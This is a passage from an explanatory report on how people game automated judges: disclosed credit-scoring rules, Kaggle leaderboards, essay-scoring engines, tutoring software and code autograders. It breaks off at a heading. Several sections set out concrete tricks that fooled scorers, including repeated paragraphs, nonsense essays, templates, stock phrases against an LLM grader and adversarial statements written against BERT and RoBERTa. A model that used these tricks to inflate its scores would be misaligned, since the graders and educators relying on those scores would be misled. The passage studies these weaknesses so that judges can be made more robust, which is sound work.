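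A case that Björkegren and colleagues quote from a 2015 Bloomberg article suggests that someone who can test a rule repeatedly could learn a great deal about it. A fraudster studied a phone-based lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, and then took $30,000 in a single day. The cards let the fraudster test the same rule many times, which the Nairobi participants could not do.

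### What people change first

Björkegren and colleagues used the simple challenges to estimate c, the cost of changing each behaviour. Under the best-response formula, someone who earns one cent per action will change the behaviour by 1/c. The table gives their estimates of c and the predicted response to a one-cent reward.

| Behaviour | c | Extra actions per week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
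| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Outgoing calls | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Incoming calls | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Outgoing calls that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap and a friend can easily send a few more, but getting texts from additional people takes more organising. Participants also found indirect methods. Paying them for missed incoming calls significantly increased the number of texts they sent, possibly because they were asking contacts to ring. The individual figures are rough, especially for texts, where a direct estimate was 24.5 extra texts for each cent, with a standard error of 16.

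People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only about 9% easier than the rest, so self-rated technical skill is a poor way to tell who will game a rule.

Outsiders are not very good at predicting these costs either. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers but also some specialists in economics and computer science, how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured ones.

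### How much accuracy disclosure costs

The researchers used the cost estimates to build a second kind of rule, which they call strategy-robust. An ordinary rule picks the weights that best predict a person's income, say, from normal phone use. The robust rule picks weights that should predict it best after people have responded. In the notation of the previous section, with y as the true value, it minimises the average of

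(y − b − w·(x₀ + C⁻¹w))².

The term x₀ + C⁻¹w is the best response to the weights w, so it predicts the behaviour that each candidate set of weights would cause. In the rule for income, the penalty on outgoing texts fell from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, while the payment for outgoing calls fell only slightly. Incoming texts dropped out of the rule, and it gained a small penalty on evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

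Björkegren and colleagues measured each rule's error as the typical difference between what it paid people and what they should have received given their true characteristics. The figures combine results from all the complex challenges.

| | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Transparent | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Replacing the secret ordinary rule with a published robust one raised the error by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points), but that figure includes the benefit of switching rules. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by about 11% compared with keeping it secret.

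These percentages are not general estimates of how much publishing a rule reduces its performance. Phone use was a weak predictor, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. Björkegren and colleagues also preferred targets for which the two rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge that such targets tend to be more sensitive to gaming than randomly chosen ones. For income alone, the difference between the two published rules was too small to be statistically reliable.

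People gamed the published ordinary rule much less than the best-response model predicted. The predicted error was $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. The model assumes that everyone calculates and makes the ideal change, whereas a real participant may glance at the published rule and make a few extra calls. The model is therefore better at identifying which rules are vulnerable than at predicting how much people will game them.

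An organisation could instead wait for people to game its rule and then refit the weights to their new behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach with the Kenyan cost estimates. After about four rounds, the refitted rule performed almost as well as the robust rule, but further rounds made it worse. Each refit responds to the previous round of gaming, and people then respond to the new weights.

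### Writers paid to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people get an immediate answer to every attempt, unlike the Nairobi participants. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early example. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. A paid writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and tried to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. The writer saw the model's answer and could try again. Other people then checked whether the writer's label was correct.

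| Round | Target | Average tries per confirmed success | Median tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 3.4 | 2 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | RoBERTa, with training on round 1 | 6.4 | 4 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with training on rounds 1 and 2 | 6.4 | 4 | 4.7 minutes |

Half of the confirmed successes in the first round took no more than two tries. That is far too few to learn a model's rule, but the writers only had to find one statement that the model misread. They could draw on their own ideas about what confuses a machine, such as arithmetic or unusual wording. Some apparent successes were the writers' own mistakes. In that round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of statements, but the checkers confirmed that the model was wrong on only 18.3%.

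It is unclear whether individual writers improved with practice across the rounds, because the targets also became stronger. Writers took less time on average in round 3, perhaps because they had more experience, but the passages had also changed. BERT and RoBERTa are very weak by current standards, so the number of tries is a poor guide to how long it would take to fool a modern LLM judge.

Later studies tested how useful the writers' examples were as training data. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik et al., 2021) found that models trained on such examples usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of ordinary ones. The writers had apparently found real weaknesses, but their examples were not representative of the task. Results were better with more rounds. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds on a small set of passages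 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022). Models trained on the resulting examples made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts than models trained on ordinary examples.

### Why Kaggle entrants overfit so little

Machine-learning contests give people many queries and precise scores, yet entrants rarely seem to exploit them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence that adapting to the public labels had substantially inflated public scores. This extends what Blum and Hardt saw in a single contest.

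On a large test set, submitting many models raises an entrant's best score only slightly through luck. A model that is right 90% of the time, tested on 10,000 public labels, has a score with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If an entrant submits 100 equally good models with independent errors, the luckiest will score about 0.75 points above its true accuracy. In practice the gain should be smaller still, because an entrant's models tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 models give far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers agreed with one another much more often than their accuracy alone would imply.

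But the majority-vote attack from the previous section shows that entrants could inflate a public score much further if they tried. They have good reason not to, since the private score decides the prizes and an entrant who optimizes for the public labels may choose a worse final model. *Adversarial NLI*, by contrast, asked its writers to fool the model. A student graded directly by an essay scorer has incentives more like those writers' than a Kaggle entrant's. The low overfitting on Kaggle is therefore good evidence that many queries do little harm when a hidden second score decides the result, but weak evidence about judges whose visible score is final.

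## How have writers fooled essay-scoring engines?

In 2001 Educational Testing Service (ETS) published an experiment in which it invited people to mislead its essay scorer, e-rater. ETS was considering e-rater for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Like Page's program, e-rater uses a weighted sum of features, but its features are more elaborate.

### Experts with a description of the engine

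Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, recruited 27 writers, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. Each writer received a description of e-rater's general approach, its techniques and the cue words it looked for. The writers were asked to write two essays for each of two exam questions, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers then graded the essays without knowing what each writer had intended.

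*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that writers submitted 63 essays and expected 30 of them to score too high. Of those 30, 26 did.

| E-rater's score minus the readers' average | Essays |
|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 |
| 2 to 3 points | 5 |
| 1 to 1½ points | 12 |
| ½ point | 6 |
| No higher than the readers' average | 4 |

When two readers differ by one point, no whole-number score can match their average, so a gap of half a point may mean nothing. Excluding those gaps leaves 20 of the 30 essays, each with a gap of at least one point on a six-point scale. The writers were much worse at getting an essay underrated, and succeeded with only 10 of 24.

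The largest gaps came from repeating text. One trick was to repeat the same set of paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat a single paragraph, each time changing the first sentence slightly, using a few new key words and reordering the other sentences. Writers also succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

An e-rater model of about the same date came within a point of the human score on 93% of ordinary GRE essays, but e-rater did so on about 65% of these essays. The two human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of them, so the essays were not simply hard to grade.

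The writers started with a description of the engine, so their success is weak evidence of how quickly someone could find the same tricks using only its scores.

### Three queries to the Intelligent Essay Assessor

*Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*, by Tim McGee, describes how one person learned about an essay-scoring engine by changing essays and watching the scores. McGee ran a college writing programme. In 2001, the engine's makers were advertising it as software that understood the meaning of essays. The engine relies on latent semantic analysis, which represents a text by its words and how those words tend to occur together in a large body of writing. This analysis does not use grammar or word order.

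The company's website had a demonstration page with sample essays and their scores, so McGee could compare each altered essay with a known baseline.

| Change | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the order of all 13 sentences in a biology essay | 4 out of 5 | 4 |
| Reversed the facts in all 24 sentences of a history essay | 5 out of 5 | 5 |
| Scrambled a psychology answer into nonsense | 7 out of 10 | 7 |

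McGee reversed the order of the sentences in a biology essay about how blood moves around the body, so that it opened with the last step of the cycle and ended with the definition of the heart. McGee expected at least the marks for style and content to fall, but none of the marks changed. One query was enough to show that sentence order had no effect on them.

The second query tested whether factual errors would change the marks. The original history essay said the United States faced many problems in 1938, after the crash of 1929. McGee's version said it faced few problems in 1929, after a crash in 1938, and described Franklin Roosevelt as a radical instead of a moderate. All the marks stayed the same. Latent semantic analysis is weak at these distinctions because words with opposite meanings, such as "expand" and "diminish", tend to appear in similar contexts.

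For the third query, McGee kept most of the vocabulary of an answer about brain damage but garbled the syntax and the diagnosis. In one sentence, McGee now proposed fastening the patient's angular gyrus to the occipital lobe. The content mark fell from 7 to 6, but the mechanics mark rose from 6 to 7, and the overall score stayed at 7. McGee had changed both the word order and some of the words, so we can't tell from this query which change lowered the content mark.

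McGee learned a good deal from three queries because each change was so large that any reader would have marked the essay down. An unchanged score therefore showed that the engine had missed a serious fault, whereas after a small edit it would have shown very little. A student who knew these results would see no need to check facts or plan the order of an argument. But none of the changes raised an overall score, so the student would still have to find out what earned marks. Four years later, after the publisher Pearson had bought the company, McGee's three altered essays still got the same scores.

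### Nonsense with a top score

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. The program takes one to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. The group worked mainly from ETS's published description of e-rater's features and met once a week for four weeks. BABEL essays got high scores from all four engines the group could use, including MY Access!, the program in the Santa Clarita classrooms.

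Perelman tested e-rater through an ETS website where people preparing for the GRE could pay to have practice essays scored. One essay that got the top score began, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman submitted 38 essays, and none scored below 4 out of 6. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words.

BABEL normally writes about 500 words, but e-rater accepted up to 1,000, so to make a longer essay Perelman generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. According to Perelman, e-rater measures an essay's development and organisation from the number and average length of its sections, and a longer essay can have more sections and longer ones. Length also affected scores in other engines. Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early engines,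 and it got only 2s and 3s.

Of the 16 top-scoring essays, 14 were long, but measuring the effect of length also requires knowing how many long essays got a 4 or a 5. A later ETS study, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), allows a rough comparison. The researchers generated 106,239 BABEL essays without doubling their length, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. Doubling the length may therefore have added about a point.

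A practice site is useful for studying a scorer if the real exam uses the same formula. Wendler and Bridgeman report that ETS scores GRE essays with a general formula for each type of question instead of fitting a new one to every question. Whatever raises the score on a practice question should also raise it on a question of the same type that the candidate has never seen.

### Why replacing a few words gained so little

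*On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014), from the same year as BABEL, tested a trick that a student could use. The researchers randomly chose up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays and replaced them with longer, rarer synonyms. According to Cahill and colleagues, 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same.

Rounding explains part of this. If e-rater rounds to whole points and the essays lie evenly between the cut-offs, raising every unrounded score by 0.1 would move only one essay in ten to a higher score. The result is therefore consistent with an average gain of 0.1 to 0.2 points, even if every score that changed went up. That gain is small, but so was the amount of text involved, since 5% of a 200-word essay is ten words.

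BABEL uses rare words throughout. Cahill and colleagues compared its essays with student essays that had similar e-rater scores, using a statistic that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For vocabulary sophistication the figure was 1.00 on all five writing tasks in the study, meaning that BABEL's vocabulary was outside the range of anything the students wrote. The essays were more alike in mechanics, such as spelling, where the figure was between 0.21 and 0.37. A weighted sum has no check for implausible values, so they can raise a score like any others.

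The two experiments also differed in features other than vocabulary. Bejar and colleagues left each essay's length, structure and errors unchanged. BABEL essays are long, have tidy paragraphs with transitions and contain no spelling mistakes, so they score well on many features. A random synonym can also be slightly wrong in context, and e-rater measures whether words go together in the usual way, so some replacements may have gained points for vocabulary but lost them for unusual word combinations.

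Neither result applies directly to a student who pads every paragraph and has memorised a hundred impressive words, because that student's essay would fall somewhere between the two experiments.

### Coached essays from mainland China

Coaching schools could teach that kind of writing, which may explain one large difference between e-rater's scores and those of human readers. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China much higher than human readers did. On the essays that argue for a position, the gap was 0.60 standard deviations, which Perelman puts at over half a point on the six-point scale.

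The researchers suggested that coaching schools in mainland China have students memorise long passages to reproduce in the exam. A human reader who notices that such a passage is slightly off topic gives it a low mark, but e-rater gives it a high one because it is grammatical and well organised. Another possible cause, according to Perelman, is that human readers were penalising mistakes that the engine missed. Mandarin has no articles, and ETS's classroom version of e-rater detected only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors. A further ETS study, summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman, concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued long essays and sometimes undervalued content.

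Essays from Taiwan help to separate these explanations. Wendler and Bridgeman report no such gap there, although people in Taiwan also speak Mandarin. Missed article errors alone should have produced a gap in both places, so the comparison favours coaching or something else specific to the mainland. It doesn't prove that coaching was the cause, since the two groups may have differed in their command of English or in how much they wrote. Even if coaching was the cause, the schools may not have been targeting e-rater, because a memorised passage also helps with a human reader who doesn't recognise it.

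Machine and human scores can also differ without coaching. E-rater gave African American test takers lower scores than human readers did. Perelman attributes this to e-rater detecting non-standard verb forms better than missing articles.

### Templates for the Pearson Test of English

The evidence of deliberate gaming is clearer for the Pearson Test of English (PTE), which people take to qualify for jobs, university places and residence permits. Software scores its essays. Memorising a complete essay helps little because the test draws on a large pool of questions, so candidates memorise templates, which are essays with gaps for the topic. One begins, "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge", and continues with advanced vocabulary and varied sentences that would suit almost any question.

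*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pearson responded to templated answers. Candidates find templates on forums, on social media and through test-preparation companies. One candidate can afford to take the test only a few times, but candidates who compare results online can learn a scoring rule from many more attempts.

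Pearson added a detector that works alongside the scorer. It compares each stretch of an essay with known templates and with the question, allowing for small changes in wording, and counts the words that match neither. A classifier uses these counts to decide whether the essay is mostly template. Pearson set it to avoid wrongly flagging essays. In a test on 106 essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that experts had labelled as heavily templated and none of the other 51.

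After the first release, the detection rate fell steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that candidates had switched to new templates, and confirmed it by checking recent essays and online discussions. Forum users and influencers were telling people that the "algorithm had changed". Pearson updated its list and developed ways to find new templates automatically. Detections jumped after each new release, then declined again. Pearson keeps the percentages and dates secret, so readers can't tell how many candidates used templates or how quickly they adapted.

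The advice to candidates also changed. Online videos increasingly warned that a template alone would not get a high score, and told candidates to answer the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid errors. Samant and colleagues find this encouraging because it amounts to telling candidates to write correct English. But they don't report independent grades for essays from before and after the change, so the size of the judge gap at either time is unknown.

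### How the engines' makers reply

McGee reports that one of ETS's standard replies was to accept that people could design essays to trick e-rater, but to argue that a fair test should use "good faith" essays, of the kind real students would submit. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy on the essays that students write now. But students can change what they write once they know what scores well, as the PTE candidates did.

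ETS also uses human readers. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail as the only scorer in a high-stakes exam. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a procedure in which e-rater only checks the human score and any disagreement brings in another reader, so fooling e-rater would not directly raise a candidate's score. By 2020, however, the ETS web page that Perelman quotes described a different procedure for the GRE. If the human and e-rater scores closely agreed, the final score was their average; otherwise, a second reader took over. A BABEL essay would still fail under that rule, because the two scores would be far apart. But a candidate who gained one extra point from e-rater without causing a disagreement would raise the final score by half a point.

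Human raters can also miss gaming. Samant and colleagues note that a rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and becomes suspicious only after seeing nearly the same wording several times. When two raters each labelled 4,000 essays as templated or not, they agreed on 77%.

A third defence is to flag suspicious essays. After the 2001 experiment, ETS added flags for repetition, and Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) say in *Stumping e-rater* that flagged essays go straight to human readers without an e-rater score. Other flags cover essays that are off topic, restate the question or are unusually long or short. None of the BABEL essays that Cahill and colleagues generated triggered any of them.

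A 2016 version of e-rater added features for grammar and coherence. It lowered the scores of many of BABEL's nonsense essays to 3 on three of the five tasks, but made little difference on the other two. Perelman notes that nearly all the nonsense essays still got a 5 on a task in which English learners compare two sources.

Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise BABEL essays using e-rater's features. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, where it flagged 76 according to the article's abstract and 90 according to its results table. Human graders had given all but one of the flagged essays a score of 1 or judged them impossible to score, so the flag posed little risk to honest candidates. A flagged exam essay goes to a human reader, but on a practice site with no readers it can receive a zero.

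Perelman objected that the flag solved a problem nobody had, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. The flag stops BABEL essays from getting a score but leaves in place the formula that rewarded them. He thinks a student who pads an essay and adds memorised long words would almost certainly escape the flag. Cahill and colleagues partly agree, saying that essays with some nonsense among reasonable sentences would be harder to detect. But they cite Bejar and colleagues' results as a reason to doubt that such essays would gain much.

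They also tested a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive student essays. On the task with two sources, the ranges overlapped considerably, so a cut-off strict enough to catch the nonsense essays would also flag some written by real students.

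The makers also argue that gaming an engine takes skill, so anyone who can do it must already write well. Page made an early version of this argument, and the newer advice to PTE candidates gives it some support. But the most successful trick in the 2001 experiment, copying paragraphs, needed no skill. The argument becomes stronger as developers block the easy tricks, although a weak writer can still make up for a lack of skill by using someone else's template.

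### Do LLM graders share these blind spots?

How writers can fool an essay-scoring engine seems to depend on how the engine uses its language model. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that copying the essay's text, the trick from 2001, still worked on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that they had trained further on graded essays. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, put the average gain at 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

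Walsh and Ivan's own scorer uses GPT-5 models to look for specified behaviours in an answer, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, then uses a regression to turn the results into a score from 1 to 5. They altered 545 short answers by 318 students to questions about handling difficult situations at work or in class. The answers scored an average of 3.11 before the changes.

| Change to the answer | Average score | Effect in standard deviations |
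|---|---|---|
| Repeated the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added a summary of the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Used much simpler wording | 3.00 | −0.09 |
| Used more complex wording | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Substituted an answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
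| Substituted an answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repetition lowered scores, and adding a summary that made answers 77% longer had no effect. Random spelling errors made little difference until they affected about a third of characters. The most effective trick was a stock phrase promising to approach the situation "in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner". It added only 0.17 points on average, but the spread of scores also narrowed, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. A memorised answer kept part of its score when submitted for the wrong question, provided that both questions tested the same skill.

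These results are encouraging for LLM graders, but they come from one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. The answers averaged 54 words, and the scorer was supposed to ignore the quality of the writing. A grader of long essays has to reward good vocabulary and structure, so it can't ignore fancy wording in the same way. Walsh and Ivan also chose their tricks in advance and tried only one stock phrase, while a candidate who could see the scores could try dozens and combine the best.

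DeBERTa may have done worse because, like Page's regression, it learned to grade by reproducing human marks. A grader instructed to look for particular behaviours has less room to reward length.

An automated grader can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be fooled by gaming. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, a 2025 study of a system called ACTA, reports a score of 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy for real answers. But before its developers trained it on examples of gaming, ACTA marked 6%, 19% and 44% of simulated gaming answers as correct under three strategies. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that LLMs graded Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, but this doesn't guarantee that they would resist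 gaming.

LLMs differ from human markers in varying ways. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools were more generous on average. The literature review in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) includes a study of psychology essays in which the machine was more lenient than instructors on weak work but harsher on strong work. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that biases varied by criterion and that models were particularly strict on mechanics. A student graded by such a model could gain more marks from proofreading than a human marker would give.

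Other known biases more closely resemble the weaknesses of older engines. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews evidence that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, so Walsh and Ivan's result on padding may not hold for every grader. It also cites a 2025 finding that LLM essay scorers rate text written by GPT models more favourably than text written by people. Students could exploit this bias by having a chatbot rewrite their essays, which they could not do in 2001.

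## Do students who can resubmit learn the subject or the scorer?

A student who resubmits homework usually just wants a better mark, unlike many of the writers in the last section, who set out to fool an engine. The student may get that mark by learning the subject or by learning what the software rewards, and some students learn neither. Two checks help to tell these outcomes apart. Independent readers can grade the first and last drafts, which gives the judge gap. A later piece of work, done without the software, shows whether the student has learned anything that lasts. The second check is needed because a student can finish with a good draft or a correct answer and still be unable to produce another one alone.

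### Revising essays for a higher score

Students who revise with automated feedback raise their scores on average. *Student Use of Automated Essay Evaluation Technology During Revision* (Moore and MacArthur, 2016) reviews two studies of Criterion, ETS's classroom program, which uses e-rater. Attali (2004) analysed 30,000 essays and found that those students revised improved on the traits the program measured. Shermis and colleagues (2008) followed students in grades 6 to 8 and 10 who wrote on seven topics over a year. Their scores rose, their essays became longer and more varied in vocabulary, and they made fewer errors of most kinds. But both studies relied on Criterion's own scores, so neither can measure a judge gap. They also didn't control for practice, and a year of writing might have produced the same gains without the software.

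Wilson, Olinghouse and Andrada (2014) studied pupils in grades 4 to 8 who revised essays with Project Essay Grade, a successor to Page's program. Their essays improved from draft to draft, up to a ceiling, but their essays on new topics were no better than before. The pupils had apparently fixed the faults in one essay without learning to avoid them in another. This is also some evidence against gaming, because a pupil who had discovered a trick that works on any topic, such as writing more, could have used it again on the next essay.

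The best evidence of real learning in Moore and MacArthur's review comes from Summary Street, a program that gives pupils feedback on how well their summaries cover a text and whether anything in them is redundant or irrelevant. In a 2004 experiment by Wade-Stein and Kintsch, sixth-graders who used it spent longer revising and wrote better summaries than pupils without it. Franzke and colleagues (2005) had eighth-graders write two summaries a week for four weeks, some with Summary Street and others with only a word processor's spelling and grammar checks. The Summary Street group wrote better summaries and also did better on a separate comprehension test, where tricks that worked on the program would not have helped.

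Summary Street relies on latent semantic analysis, the same technique as the engine that gave full marks to McGee's backwards history essay, so it presumably has similar blind spots. But the obvious response for a pupil who learns that a summary leaves out part of the content is to go back to the text. People can therefore learn from the feedback of a judge that would be easy to fool, as long as they respond to it in the obvious way.

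Moore and MacArthur also watched six pupils aged 12 to 14 revise two pieces of writing with MY Access!, the program from the Santa Clarita classrooms. Only pupils with low scores used the feedback to change more than spelling and punctuation. Those who made these deeper changes also made more revisions that the researchers rated as major successes. The comments on grammar and punctuation often confused the pupils. The numerical score motivated them, and knowing they would be scored led them to revise extensively before they submitted anything.

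MY Access! gives the same revision advice to all essays of the same genre and score, so a pupil who revises and gets the same score again gets no new advice. The pupils in the study by Wilson and colleagues also received much the same feedback on each draft, which may explain the ceiling that the study found.

### Trying to beat the ETIPS scorer

*Students' Experiences with an Automated Essay Scorer* (Scharber, Dexter and Riedel, 2008) describes how 25 trainee English teachers at a large American university used an essay scorer in 2003. The trainees worked through two cases in ETIPS, an online exercise about using technology in a fictional school, and answered three questions at the end of each case. They could submit drafts to the scorer as often as they liked before sending final answers to their instructor. The scorer, which had no effect on their grades, returned a predicted mark of 0,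 1 or 2 for each draft and a short description of a good answer.

Of the 24 trainees who described how the scorer influenced their answers, 16 had tried to "please and then beat the scorer", as the researchers put it, and nine had used it and then given up. A reply could count as both. The first group submitted an average of 3.6 drafts per question, and the second group 1.9.

The scorer graded more harshly than the instructor. On the first question of the first case, the scorer gave 81% of the 132 drafts a 0, while the instructor gave no trainee a 0 and gave 60% full marks. Eighteen trainees handed in exactly the draft they had last submitted to the scorer, and the instructor's marks for those answers averaged 1.5 points higher than the scorer's, out of a maximum of 2.

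Scharber and colleagues went through four trainees' logs draft by draft. The table shows how many revised answers the trainees resubmitted to the scorer.

| Trainee | Revised answers submitted | Times the score rose | Instructor's marks, case 1 | Instructor's marks, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacy | 8 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Adam | 7 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Mitch | 5 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
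| Erica | 1 | 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

Stacy submitted eight versions of one answer, adding facts about the school, a reference to the principle behind the case and a statistic on pupils' achievement. Every version got a 0, and then the instructor gave the answer full marks. "I became a human robot," Stacy told the researchers. Adam inserted keywords from the rubric, which did not change the score. Only one score rose in 21 attempts, after Adam added an example from the case, which the instructor also wanted to see.

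Two of the researchers then graded the successive drafts using the instructor's rubric. Those grades did not improve either, although most of the answers could have scored higher. The judge gap was close to zero only because neither score improved. These four trainees learned little about the scorer and, as far as the rubric can measure, did not improve their answers.

Students' accounts of how a judge behaved may be unreliable. Mitch said in an interview that tiny changes sometimes altered the score while significant improvements did not. In the log, however, none of Mitch's changes altered a score, except that one answer went from no score to a 0.

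On the first case, trainees who submitted more drafts tended to get higher marks from the instructor (a correlation of .42), which Scharber and colleagues count in the scorer's favour. But conscientious trainees may both submit more drafts and write better answers from the start, and the regraded drafts show no sign that resubmitting helped. The correlation disappeared on the second case. Adam thought that trying to beat the scorer had been a distraction from the case itself. On the second case, Adam stopped trying to beat it, read nearly every page about the school and got a higher mark on one question, though practice could also explain the higher mark.

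### Guessing and clicking through hints

Maths tutoring software gives much clearer feedback than the ETIPS scorer. A Cognitive Tutor, for example, breaks each problem into steps and marks every step right or wrong. A student who is stuck can ask for increasingly specific hints, the last of which gives the answer. Students can therefore finish a problem without solving it. Some click straight through the hints. Others type 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program accepts a number, or try every box in a multiple-choice question, which takes an average of 2.5 tries when there are four options.

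Researchers call this "gaming the system". *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) defines it as trying to succeed by exploiting the software's properties instead of by learning the material. The paper estimates that 10% to 40% of students do it at least some of the time. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report to 1973, when students worked on teletype machines. These students end up with correct answers, which the software wrongly treats as a sign that they know how to find them.

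In the best-known classroom study, *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues followed 70 students aged 12 to 14 through a two-lesson unit on scatterplots. Observers watched each student an average of about eight times, for 20 seconds each, from the corner of an eye so that the student wouldn't notice. They saw 24% of the students gaming at least once, and gaming took up 3% of the time. The true share of students who gamed is probably higher, because a student who games 3% of the time has a 78% chance of not gaming during any of eight random observations.

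Students who gamed more did worse on the test afterwards (correlation −0.38), and the correlation was still −0.34 after controlling for their earlier test results and general achievement. Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time, but its correlation with test results was weaker (−0.19) and not statistically significant. Lost time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason gamers learned less. A better explanation may be that students tend to game on the steps they find hard, and so skip the practice they most need.

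The eight students who gamed most also knew very little at the start. Baker and colleagues compared them with 24 students who knew just as little at the start but whom the observers never saw gaming.

| Group | Students | Test before | Test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, similar starting score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Everyone never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

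The frequent gamers learned something, but they gained 36 points while similar classmates gained 61. With only eight students in the first group, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10). Something else about these students, such as dislike of the subject, could also have led them both to game and to learn less.

Dislike of the subject is one of the few things reliably associated with gaming. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues gave questionnaires to 533 students in three studies and compared the answers with the amount of gaming in each student's log. They found no clear support for their expectation that gamers care more about finishing problems than about learning, which half of the 18 teachers they surveyed had listed among their top three explanations. Gaming was more common among students who found the problems frustratingly hard (a correlation of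 0.23), and less common among those who liked maths class (−0.21) or thought they were good at maths (−0.26). These relationships are weak, as the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in gaming. A few of the weaker links probably arose by chance, since the three studies included dozens of questions. Still, the results suggest that a student who games is often stuck, and not simply chasing marks.

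### Code that passes the tests

Programming courses that grade code automatically create a similar opportunity. The grader runs a student's program on a set of tests and reports whether it passes. Suppose a student has written a loop but is unsure whether it should start at 0 or 1, whether it should include the last item, and whether to round the result. That makes eight versions. If the grader reports only an overall pass or fail, and only one version is correct, trying them in random order takes 4.5 submissions on average. If it reports the results of three separate tests, each of which depends on one of the choices, the student needs at most two submissions, because the first shows which choices are wrong.

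More detailed feedback therefore helps a student who wants to understand the mistake, but also makes blind guessing faster. The finished program works either way, so an assessor who reads only the code will find no judge gap. The difference appears when the student has to write another loop in an exam. A judge gap does appear if the grader reveals its test inputs and correct outputs, because a student can then write a program that looks up those outputs. Such a program will fail on fresh tests, much as the majority-vote list in the Kaggle simulation failed on labels that the public score didn't use.

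A limit on submissions, a delay or a penalty discourages guessing. If the grader accepts one submission an hour, trying eight versions could take most of a day, while tracing the loop on paper takes a few minutes. But the same rule delays a student who has thought hard and wants to check an idea. According to Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, early attempts to prevent gaming in maths tutoring software similarly made the help less useful to students who didn't game, and those who did found new ways to do it.

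### Keywords on Edgenuity

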